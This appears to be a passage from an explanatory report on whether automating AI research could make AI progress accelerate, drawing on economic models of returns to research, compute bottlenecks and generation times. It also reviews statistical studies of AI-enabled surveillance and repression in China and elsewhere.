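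Ideas get harder to find because researchers can find each one only once and tend to find the easy ones first. Tadepalli notes that AI developers have already removed duplicated text from web training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data they train it on. Old ideas can also make new ones easier to find, as when a good programming tool speeds up later projects. β is the net of these two effects. According to GovAI, sustaining the same rate of progress in farming, drug development and computer hardware has taken many more researchers over time.

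A steady exponential trend can hide strongly diminishing returns. AI companies kept hiring people and buying chips throughout the years the trend lines cover. In the Jones model, progress would have slowed if they had stopped.

### Adding AI as a researcher

Once AI can do research, better algorithms also add to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways existing algorithms affect the discovery of new ones. The first is the direct effect from the Jones model. The second, which they call the core feedback loop, is that better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements.

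They measure each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in an input. To get the strength of the loop, they multiply the elasticities of its steps. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires that

direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new improvements) > 1

For example, suppose that 1 percent more efficiency directly raises the number of new improvements by 0.2 percent and also raises capability by 0.9 percent. If each percent of capability brings 0.8 percent more improvements, the total is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92, which is slightly too low for progress to accelerate. If AI then becomes more useful to researchers, so that each percent of capability brings 1 percent more improvements, the total rises to 1.1 and progress accelerates.

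The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is new improvements divided by existing efficiency. If a 1 percent rise in efficiency increases new improvements by more than 1 percent, the growth rate goes up, and it keeps rising as efficiency does. At exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, so efficiency grows exponentially. Below 1, the growth rate falls toward zero, even though AI is still helping with the research.

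A feedback loop is therefore not enough to make progress accelerate. Engineers have long designed computer chips on computers that contain earlier chips, yet the chip industry has needed more and more researchers to keep up its pace. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* explains that each doubling has to take less time than the one before, although it adds twice as much.

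AI may differ from chip design in how much of the research it can take over. To make this explicit, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite their condition as three factors whose product must exceed 1. The first is the returns to research, usually called *r*, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second is how much research effort rises with capability, and the third is how much capability rises with efficiency.

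If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1. This is because doubling efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, which doubles research effort. If AI does only part of the work, *r* has to be higher. For example, if *r* is 1.2 and research effort rises only 0.3 percent for each 1 percent gain in efficiency, their product is 0.36, well below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Researchers could still be getting a lot of help from AI at that level.

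### How the returns to research affect timing

Tadepalli derives a formula for how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. When efficiency rises by 1 percent, the growth rate changes by β × (*r* − 1) percent.

If a company has fixed compute, fully automated research and a β of 1, then at an *r* of 1.2 each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13 percent less time. At an *r* of 0.8, each doubling divides the growth rate by the same factor, so the next takes about 15 percent longer. The table gives the total time, in years, if the first doubling takes one year.

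| Doublings | Gain in efficiency | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 20 | about 1 million-fold | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | Never | 7.7 |

At *r* = 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 times the first doubling time. The acceleration is hard to see at first, because the doubling time takes five doublings to halve. Published estimates of *r* lie on both sides of 1, so we can't use them to choose a column.

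The value of β affects how sharply progress accelerates. With *r* at 1.2 and β at 0.5, each doubling takes only about 7 percent less time than the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 15 times as long as the first.

The length of the first doubling may matter as much as *r*. Automation would add a huge number of researchers at once, which could make the first doubling much shorter than those people achieved. If it took one month instead of one year, every figure in the table would be in months. Even with *r* at 0.8, ten doublings would then take 20 months, compared with ten years for a company that kept doubling efficiency once a year. Years of progress can therefore be compressed into months, which is an intelligence explosion in GovAI's sense, even if each doubling takes longer than the one before.

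### Compute that labour cannot replace

Adding AI researchers has so far produced more research, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model research as a combination of thinking, which AI could make abundant, and experimental compute, which stays fixed.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can make up for a shortage of one input by using more of the other. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and enough thinking can replace experiments, but if it is below 1, they are complements and each is of limited use without the other. The next table shows research output, relative to the start, when thinking grows and compute does not. It uses Whitfill and Wu's type of equation, with equal weight on both inputs.

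| Growth in thinking | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000-fold | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, as before. If it is exactly 1, progress accelerates only when *r* is above 2, with these weights. If it is below 1, a software intelligence explosion can only happen if ideas get easier to find as the technology improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

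An elasticity below 1 rules out endless acceleration but still allows a large jump in research output. In the first column, output can at most double. At an elasticity of 0.8, the ceiling would be a 16-fold increase, which could fit more than a year of progress into a month. The size of the possible jump therefore depends heavily on how close the elasticity is to 1.

Researchers disagree about whether thinking can replace experiments. With more thought, researchers can design better experiments, drop weak ideas early and run tests on small models. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test an idea at a realistic scale. To allow for this, Whitfill and Wu also build a version of the model in which the second input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best AI model. As AI models grow, each of these experiments needs more compute, so a company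 can buy many more chips and still be unable to run more experiments. More efficient algorithms don't increase the number either if the company uses the savings to train a larger AI model.

Better extrapolation would let researchers run more experiments. If they can predict the behaviour of a large model from one a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage raises output only once. But if AI keeps getting better at extrapolating, experiments will need less and less compute, and the bottleneck may loosen as fast as the rest of research speeds up. Whitfill and Wu's data led to opposite conclusions under the two versions of the model, so the theory doesn't yet establish whether the bottleneck exists.

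Data could also run short, though GovAI expects this to depend on the subject. In mathematics and coding, a model can generate attempts and learn from whether they succeed, while in biology it may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. AI research is closer to coding, because an AI agent can change a program and quickly see whether it runs better.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

The simple model also treats research effort as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this assumption implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

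Tadepalli's alternative divides research into tasks and allows AI to improve in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute (the computing power used to run finished models). Tadepalli treats higher-quality work on a task as equivalent to more output, so doing a task better counts as an efficiency improvement.

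Consider a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 9,000 AI researchers. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that research needs every task in fixed proportions, which is the strictest case of Tadepalli's model. The table gives the laboratory's research capacity, in researchers.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Chips run 9,000 AI researchers | Chips run 90,000 AI researchers |
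|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 99 percent | 10,000 | 91,000 |

If only efficiency improves, the laboratory has ten times as many AI researchers, but its 1,000 people still have to do a tenth of all the work, which limits capacity to 10,000. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which work that improves slowly comes to dominate costs as everything else gets cheaper. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same 9,000 AI researchers over more tasks and gains no capacity. It needs both improvements to reach 91,000.

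Tadepalli proves that a software intelligence explosion has the same two requirements. Each time cumulative research doubles, both efficiency and the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research capacity must more than double. In the long run, the slower-growing of the two limits progress, so even very fast growth in one can't make up for a small shortfall in the other. When researchers can partly replace a scarce task by doing more of the others, the ceiling is higher and the requirement on its growth is easier to meet, but both requirements remain.

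Many earlier models start from the point when AI can do all AI research. In Tadepalli's model, AI never reaches that point because the human share of research keeps shrinking without reaching zero, but progress can still accelerate if the share shrinks fast enough. Forecasters should therefore pay more attention to how fast research is being automated than to when it will be fully automated. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that efficiency is more likely than capability to limit progress.

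However, the capability condition relies on Tadepalli's strong assumption that each percent of progress removes the same percentage of the remaining human tasks. That could fail if the last tasks differ in kind, such as judging which research directions are worth years of work. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy that automates tasks by collecting data about them, and find that labour's share of tasks falls only slowly in the long run. If AI research followed the same pattern, with the human share falling from 10 percent after ten years to 5 percent after twenty, the ceiling would rise too slowly to sustain an acceleration.

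Tadepalli's model also covers only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out those used for experiments and training. A company could therefore meet both conditions and still face the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu describe.

### Narrow gains and growth spurts

Algorithmic efficiency may also accelerate without changing most other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities are part of the core feedback loop. An AI system could become very good at speeding up training code, because a computer can measure the result, but improve much less at negotiating contracts or running a hospital.

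Broad capabilities accelerate only if gains in algorithmic efficiency keep carrying over to them. Suppose the core condition adds up to 1.2, so each 1 percent gain in efficiency raises efficiency's growth rate by 0.2 percent. If each 1 percent gain also weakens the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities by 0.3 percent, the growth of broad capabilities slows by 0.1 percent with each gain. Customers would then notice less and less change even as the company's algorithms improved faster and faster.

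Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the split between narrow and broad acceleration is a simplification. An acceleration might cover all work that a computer can check, including much of mathematics and most programming, and so have large but uneven effects on the economy. Skills could also spread to other work later.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of self-improving agents, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. For example, engineers may run a fixed procedure that proposes changes to an agent, tests them and keeps the best ones. The agent improves with every round while the procedure stays the same. The loop is recursive only if the procedure improves too.

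Even a real acceleration can be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose a training process uses 100 units of compute, half in a part that AI can improve and half in a part that it can't. Doubling the efficiency of the first part cuts the total to 75 units, and doubling it again cuts the total to 62.5. However much AI improves this part, the total can't fall below 50, so overall efficiency can't more than double unless AI starts to improve the other half.

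Some algorithms can also be improved only so far. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50 percent of the chip's capacity, it can be made at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains in work where checking results takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster. They expect smaller early gains in designing new kinds of model, where checking takes more. A period of faster growth could therefore begin with large measured gains in the work that is easiest for AI to do.

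During a spurt, the acceleration condition holds only for a while. A forecaster who measured a total of 1.1 this year could correctly say that progress was accelerating, but it might not still be accelerating next year. To know how long the acceleration will last, the forecaster needs to know which parts of the work AI is improving and how much further each part can improve.

### Why a singularity needs an ever-shorter loop

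The column for *r* = 1.2 reaches infinity because the equations are continuous, so each tiny improvement immediately helps to find the next. In reality, a company has to design, train and deploy a new system before that system can contribute. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time each cycle takes the generation time and argues that the usual models neglect it.

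If each generation of AI takes at least some minimum time, capability can grow faster than any exponential but can't become infinite at a definite date. If each generation takes three months, for example, there are four generations in a year. Each makes a finite improvement, so capability is still finite at the end of the year, even if the first generation brings a tenfold improvement and the next a thousandfold one.

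A singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. If the generations take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. But if they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. When infinitely many generations do fit, even a small fixed gain from each one is enough to reach infinity.

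Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing speeds were doubling about every two years. If AI did the research behind that trend, each doubling would make the AI think twice as fast and halve the time to the next doubling. The doublings would take 2 years, then 1, then 1/2, and so on, so computing speed would reach a singularity after 4 years.

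Generation time differs from doubling time, the measure in the table of returns. A company could keep a three-month generation and still reduce its doubling time by making each new model a bigger improvement than the last. With *r* at 1.2, the twentieth doubling takes about 26 days. GovAI notes that training runs can now take three months or more. A three-month generation would have to bring an 11-fold gain to match that doubling time, and the AI researchers would have to find the gain without help from the models they were still training. The smooth curve therefore becomes too optimistic well before it reaches infinity.

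Some loops are much shorter than a training run. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, and companies can keep improving a model after its main training. But Ord expects the gains from such quick changes to run out if the underlying model stays the same. Ord thinks AI could greatly reduce the generation time in each part of the process, but only down to some minimum.

If each generation improves capability by a constant percentage, progress would go through four phases. Capability would first grow exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth would then speed up as automation shortens the generations. Once the generations can't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again but much faster, and it would finally level off as the system approaches some limit. The model with a singularity could describe the second phase well and still be wrong about the later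 phases.

Ord's argument is convincing against a literal singularity, which hardly anyone expects, but weaker against an intelligence explosion. If capability grows 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on, there is never a singularity, but capability is about 310 times higher after a year. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers.

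The choice of measure can create a singularity even when nothing dramatic happens. As a system approaches perfect reliability, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, while its share of correct answers only rises to 100 percent. METR's time horizon is a similar measure. Ord argues that even an infinite time horizon would show only perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, and that the system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

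### The slower loop through revenue and chips

All the models described so far keep the number of chips fixed, but companies that sell better AI can buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this economic feedback loop to the technological one. More capable AI raises economic output, and part of that output pays for more research. The model also includes several research sectors, so progress in one, such as software, can make research in another more productive.

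They find that growth becomes explosive if all the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is. Cunningham and colleagues adapt the condition to AI companies by adding three contributions, which must total more than 1. Suppose the loop through algorithms contributes 0.6, which is too little to sustain acceleration by itself. If higher revenue pays for training chips and data that contribute another 0.24, and for research chips that contribute 0.18, the total is 1.02 and progress accelerates.

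The loop can run through the whole economy or through one company. A company can spend its revenue on chips without waiting for national output to rise, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. One company can also buy more chips without raising their price much. If every AI company buys more at once, chip factories may reach their limits, and some of the extra money will go into higher prices.

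A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while new chip factories and data centres take years to build. Ord estimates that replacing the process that prints today's most advanced chips would take decades. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the feedback loops outside algorithms may take five to 20 years rather than a few months. These slower loops don't require AI to reach superintelligence.

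In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years, which is near the fast end of that range. Ord's objection applies to the last part of such a path, since chip production has some of the longest generation times. Davidson and colleagues also find that hard-to-automate tasks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's condition on capability.

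The economic loop depends on broad capabilities, because customers pay for useful work and care little about how efficiently a company trains its models. If AI's gains stayed narrow, revenue would grow slowly, leaving less money for chips. Revenue from broader gains could pay for the experiments needed to keep software improving. A company with broad gains might see its progress jump when it automated research, level off when it ran out of compute for experiments, and speed up again as new data centres opened.

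## Statistical studies of surveillance, propaganda and political regimes

Economists and political scientists have tested parts of these models against data. Most of the evidence comes from China, where local governments bought cameras and face recognition at different times, so researchers can compare places with more and less of each. Nearly all the data predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the results are about cameras, face recognition and population databases, not AI that can read messages or hold a conversation.

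### Comparisons between countries

In a 2025 paper, Chu and colleagues tested their complementarity argument on cross-country data from roughly the previous ten years. They found that advances in AI and in information and communication technology had held back democracy in many countries.

These studies treat AI and ICT as a single thing, but ICT includes the internet and mobile phones, which have political effects of their own. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites research from a broad range of settings in which ICT and social media helped protest movements and populist parties. A populist party that wins an election and then attacks the courts lowers its country's democracy score, even if the state uses no surveillance.

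Reverse causation is just as hard to rule out. A government that has already decided to tighten control may buy AI for that purpose. AI and democratic decline would then be correlated even if the AI had no effect. Evidence from China suggests that governments do buy AI for this reason.

Chehoudi's *Artificial intelligence and democracy* also found that more AI development goes with less democracy, in data from 2010 to 2023 on 72 countries with published national AI strategies. The study used two-way fixed effects, a method that removes permanent differences between countries and any change that all countries share in a given year. Without removing the shared changes, AI development and democracy would be correlated even if neither affected the other, because AI has advanced almost everywhere while the average level of democracy has fallen.

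For example, suppose one country's AI score rises by 30 points and its democracy score falls by 0.05, while another's AI score rises by 10 points and its democracy score falls by 0.03. The method uses only the difference between the two countries' changes, so it links an extra 20-point rise in AI score with an extra 0.02 fall in democracy score.

The method can't control for a cause that changes within one country, such as a new president who funds a national AI programme and also packs the courts. The sample also leaves out countries that never published a strategy. Chehoudi suggests that well-established parliamentary systems may handle AI's harmful effects better than presidential ones.

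Cross-country comparisons have the advantage that a democracy score reflects how AI helped journalists and opposition parties as well as the police. This matters because the hypothesis of authoritarian bias is about which side AI helps more. Studies within China can identify causes more convincingly, but they measure only the government's tools.

### Unrest and police purchases in China

Beraja and colleagues began with 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats. The episodes came from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They matched these episodes with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, picking out the ones in which police and other security agencies hired face-recognition companies. They then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, quarter by quarter.

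When a prefecture had about 18 more episodes of unrest in a quarter (one standard deviation), its security agencies bought about 0.7 more face recognition contracts in the next quarter (0.20 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7. The average prefecture had only 2.4 episodes per quarter, so a few prefectures with very high unrest probably have a lot of influence on the result.

Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest and rose most in the quarter after it, so officials seem to have been reacting to the unrest. Security agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. But something else could still explain both the unrest and the purchases. A fast-growing city, for example, may have more disputes over land and more money for technology. Beraja and colleagues adjusted for economic output, population and government revenue, but they could not adjust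 for every possible factor.

### Using the weather to isolate the effect

They therefore used the weather, which affects unrest but has nothing to do with local politics or growth. A storm can keep protesters at home, or do damage that makes people angry.

Beraja and colleagues used 18 weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and wind speed, to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have each day. An algorithm chose the combinations that predicted best. Many of these included whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, because the weather makes little difference when nobody wants to protest. The researchers then added up the predictions for each quarter and used them in place of actual unrest to explain police purchases of face recognition. If the police still buy more after a quarter in which the weather made protest more likely, local growth or politics is an unlikely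 explanation.

With this method, called instrumental variables, one standard deviation more unrest led to 0.38 standard deviations more purchases. That figure depends partly on how the algorithm randomly divided the data. When Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with 100 random divisions, the median was 0.24. This is close to the 0.20 from the simpler comparison and is probably a better estimate than 0.38.

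The method works only if the weather affects purchases solely through unrest. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, doubts that this condition holds for weather in general. Researchers have used the weather to isolate the effects of many different variables, and each variable is another route by which the weather could influence an outcome. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and identified 194 possible violations of the condition. Plausible direct effects of the weather were often large enough to overturn published results.

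For face recognition, one such route would be a storm that breaks cameras, which the police then replace with a more modern system. Beraja and colleagues found that the weather alone, without information on unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases. This is some evidence against that explanation, because storms would break cameras on days without unrest too.

### Whether face recognition reduces unrest

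Beraja and colleagues asked if weather that usually brings people onto the streets had less effect on unrest where the police already owned more face recognition. Comparing unrest across prefectures would make the technology appear to cause unrest, because the prefectures with the most unrest buy the most face recognition. The table shows how much the weather's effect changes when a prefecture has one standard deviation more of each technology.

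| Technology the prefecture already has | Change in the effect of protest-friendly weather |
|---|---|
| Face recognition bought by security agencies | About 25 percent smaller |
| Face recognition and cameras together | More than 50 percent smaller |
| Cameras alone | No effective reduction |
| Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | About 5 percent smaller, which could be chance |

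If the result arose because well-run local governments had both more technology and less unrest, face recognition in hospitals and schools should also have been associated with less unrest, but the last row shows that it was not. Past unrest did not change the effect of the weather either, so the result doesn't seem to come from protesters being worn out or already in prison.

The 25 percent figure is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to about half. It also applies only to the additional unrest that favourable weather brings. In a quarter with average weather, one standard deviation more face recognition was associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, or about one episode fewer every seven quarters. This comparison probably understates the benefit to the police, since they buy more of the technology where they expect trouble. Still, the effect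 on total unrest could be quite small. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

Another threat to the finding is that GDELT counts only unrest that reaches the news. If police with face recognition also find and silence people who post videos of protests, recorded unrest will fall more than actual unrest. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest and that counts from Radio Free Asia are very similar. They add that the results hold separately for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity.

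They also found that prefectures hired fewer police in the year after buying face recognition, and that a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This fits the model of replaced cooperation, in which AI reduces the number of people who could refuse an order, though it doesn't show that anyone would have refused.

### Newer data on cameras and officials

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, an August 2026 conference paper, used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs taken at 577,637 places in China. It linked the cameras to 136,330 protests, about 15 times as many events as in *AI-tocracy*, and to city governments' purchases of face recognition.

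Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were densest. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on the total number of protests in a city. Protests were rarer in the most heavily watched spots, but only within 200 metres, and some appear to have moved 200 to 400 metres away. The proposed explanation is that cameras make people avoid particular streets, while face recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows.

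This agrees with Beraja and colleagues' finding that cameras alone do little. But the city-level result is a correlation, and cities that buy face recognition may also have more police and stricter party officials. Both studies also depend on procurement records, which show what a government bought but not how well it used the equipment.

Local officials have to act on what the cameras find, and they may not do so. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) summarises research by the sociologist Han Zhang on this problem. Chinese cities employ "grid workers", who each monitor the households in a small area and settle disputes there. Many now have to carry phones that track their location, and to upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol.

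Zhang's team used 51,611 procurement contracts to separate surveillance of citizens from surveillance of grid workers. Protests fell in cities that began monitoring grid workers digitally. The fall was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was not necessarily large. Cities also choose when to start monitoring and may do so as part of a wider crackdown, which could itself explain the fall. Even so, this is some of the first quantitative evidence that AI helps rulers by making their own staff easier to control.

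The effect of surveillance may also fade. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that constant monitoring makes people follow rules they might otherwise ignore, but less so as they get used to it and learn what they can get away with. If so, studies of newly installed systems would overestimate the long-term effect.

### More arrests and fewer benefits

A government that learns who its opponents are could address their complaints or arrest them. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that better surveillance pushes dictators towards arrests. A dictator who can't tell committed opponents from people with milder complaints has to spend money on everyone, for example through welfare, to keep the milder group from protesting. Once the police can identify the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

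Xu tested this using the Golden Shield Project, China's national police surveillance system, which reached different places at different times. The first phase included population databases, internet monitoring and identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a watch list bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could send officers to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and the other 280 or so finished later.

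Xu's main method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time in places with and without a finished system. If security spending rises from 100 to 140 in the first group and from 100 to 128 in the second, the method attributes 12 of the 40 to the system. That estimate is correct only if spending in both groups would have risen at the same pace without the system.

In one model of data on about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007, completing the Golden Shield raised spending on public security by 11.6 percent. The estimate was 3.6 percent in another model, which allows for the possibility that past spending influenced where the system was finished first. If either model is correct, the true effect lies between the two figures. The spending data exclude most of the cost of the system, because the central government paid for it.

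The spending data cover only two years after the first phase ended, and most of the rise came in the second year. The Ministry of Public Security had honoured the 40 prefectures for excellent work on the project, so their police may have been unusually capable or well connected, and such forces might have obtained bigger budgets anyway.

The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners for this phase using human rights organisations' records of 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017. Pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more activists a year than other counties, compared with an average of 0.13, so the number of prisoners almost doubled. Across all pilot counties, that is about 66 more recorded prisoners a year.

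The second comparison is more convincing than the first because the pilot counties were spread fairly evenly across provinces and past arrests did not predict which counties the government chose. But there are few known prisoners, and they are distributed very unevenly, with 256 detentions in a single county. Human rights groups may also hear about arrests more easily in some places than in others.

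Xu also found that spending on welfare, agriculture and other public goods fell where surveillance increased. In Xu's data, the government replaced benefits with arrests, although it could in principle have used better information to make concessions where people were angry. However, the data cover an earlier generation of technology and a period of very fast economic growth in China.

### Contracts, innovation and exports

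Police purchases may also improve the technology. Beraja and colleagues followed face-recognition companies before and after each won its first contract from a security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest. Two years later, the companies had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of the new products were for shops and other commercial customers. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before the contracts, and competitors without contracts did not seem to be harmed.

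The agencies could still have picked companies that were about to succeed. To test whether government business in general helped companies, Beraja and colleagues looked at contracts from other public bodies in the same prefectures with unrest. The security contracts led to more new software than these other contracts did. The number of registered products is only a rough measure of innovation because it includes major upgrades, and the researchers describe most of the products as small inventions.

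"AI-tocracy" concludes that autocracy and innovation in face recognition can strengthen each other. Repression creates demand for the technology, the police supply money and data, and the improved product makes repression easier. The argument probably applies less well to language models, because developers train them largely on public text, whereas companies improve face recognition with images of faces, which a police force has by the millions.

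Winning a politically motivated contract also tripled a company's chance of starting to export. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215. The average number of deals per importing country was as follows:

| Seller | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
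|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more surveillance AI in total than weak democracies and autocracies did, contrary to the common picture that its buyers are mainly dictators. However, the export study found that weak democracies and autocracies bought more of it than their imports of other advanced technologies, such as robots, would suggest. They also bought about a quarter of their surveillance AI from China, compared with about 9 percent for strong democracies.

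Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to import surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest. Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern for other advanced technologies or among mature democracies, and no sign that imports had started to rise before the unrest. The pattern looks much like the behaviour of Chinese prefectures and suggests that governments expect the technology to help them keep control.

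The study is much weaker evidence that the technology works abroad. Political institutions did deteriorate around the time of these purchases, but they could have declined just as steeply without the cameras, since a government facing unrest may jail editors, ban parties and buy cameras in the same year. The data on deals also come mainly from company announcements and news reports, so secret sales are missing. American companies might be more reluctant than Chinese ones to announce sales to dictators, but leaving out American exports hardly changed the results.

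### Stasi informers as a comparison

Studies of China can't yet show how digital surveillance affects a society over decades, but research on East Germany can show the long-term effects of surveillance by informers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares counties that had different numbers of Stasi informers in the 1980s. The numbers differed partly because of how the Stasi organised itself, so the paper could compare neighbouring areas on either side of an administrative border.

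After German reunification, people in areas where there had been more informers had less trust in each other and in public institutions. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to be self-employed. An earlier version of the study by Lichter and colleagues also found less social activity. The main threat to these conclusions is that areas on either side of an administrative border may have differed in more than their informer networks. If officials on one side managed the local economy badly, for example, that could also have lowered incomes.

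AI surveillance may harm trust less than informers did. An informer was often a colleague or friend, so people who discovered this had reason to distrust those around them. A camera gives people less reason to distrust each other, although they may still distrust the state that installed it. If digital surveillance does less economic and social damage, the ruler also loses less by using it. A chatbot that passed conversations to the police would be more like an informer, because people would have confided in it.

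The study also measures how surveillance affected citizens, not whether it protected the regime. East Germany's government fell in 1989 despite having one of the densest surveillance systems in history, so close surveillance is not enough to keep a government in power. But a single case can't establish how much longer the government lasted because of its informers.

### Radio and the problem of measuring AI propaganda

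Beraja and colleagues distinguish governments that manipulate information, through propaganda and censorship, from those that use AI to monitor people and predict their behavior. Their evidence is about monitoring, and none of the estimates above is about persuasion.

Radio propaganda is a useful older comparison because researchers can measure who could receive it. Hills block the signal to one village but not the next, regardless of either village's politics. If the villages are otherwise alike, the broadcasts probably caused any difference in how they vote or behave.

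Such a comparison can show whether mass propaganda changes behaviour at all, but the size of the effect may be a poor guide to AI's effect. A radio station sends everyone the same message, while a chatbot can answer each person's objections and change its argument for the next person. On the other hand, chatbot users usually choose when to ask about politics, and they can compare answers where the government allows several chatbots, so a single radio station in a region with no other news may have had more influence than one chatbot among many.

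The effect of chatbots on political behaviour is also harder to isolate than that of radio, because hills don't block access to chatbots as they block radio signals. Chatbot use depends on income, education, age and government bans, all of which are related to political views. An outage that cut off some regions and not others would come closest to the conditions of a radio study, provided the government had not caused it in response to protests.

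## Estimates from past AI progress

AI progress accelerates itself only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Economists have begun to estimate all three, mostly using data from years when people did nearly all the research. Their estimates of the product fall both above and below 1, and changing a single input often moves an estimate from one side to the other.

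### A calibration that falls short

Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at about 1. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at the leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate.

To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they compare models' ECI scores with their training compute. Models trained with twice the compute score about 4.5 points higher, which works out to 0.065 points for a 1 percent increase. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so the elasticity of capability with respect to compute is 6.5. They assume that an improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as an equal percentage increase in compute.

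A 1 percent gain in efficiency therefore adds 0.065 ECI points. With returns of 1, progress accelerates if those 0.065 points raise research effort by more than 1 percent, or about 15 percent per full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

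Nobody has measured this response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by comparing two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey that probably overstates the effect. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. This is below 15 percent, so the condition was not met over this period.

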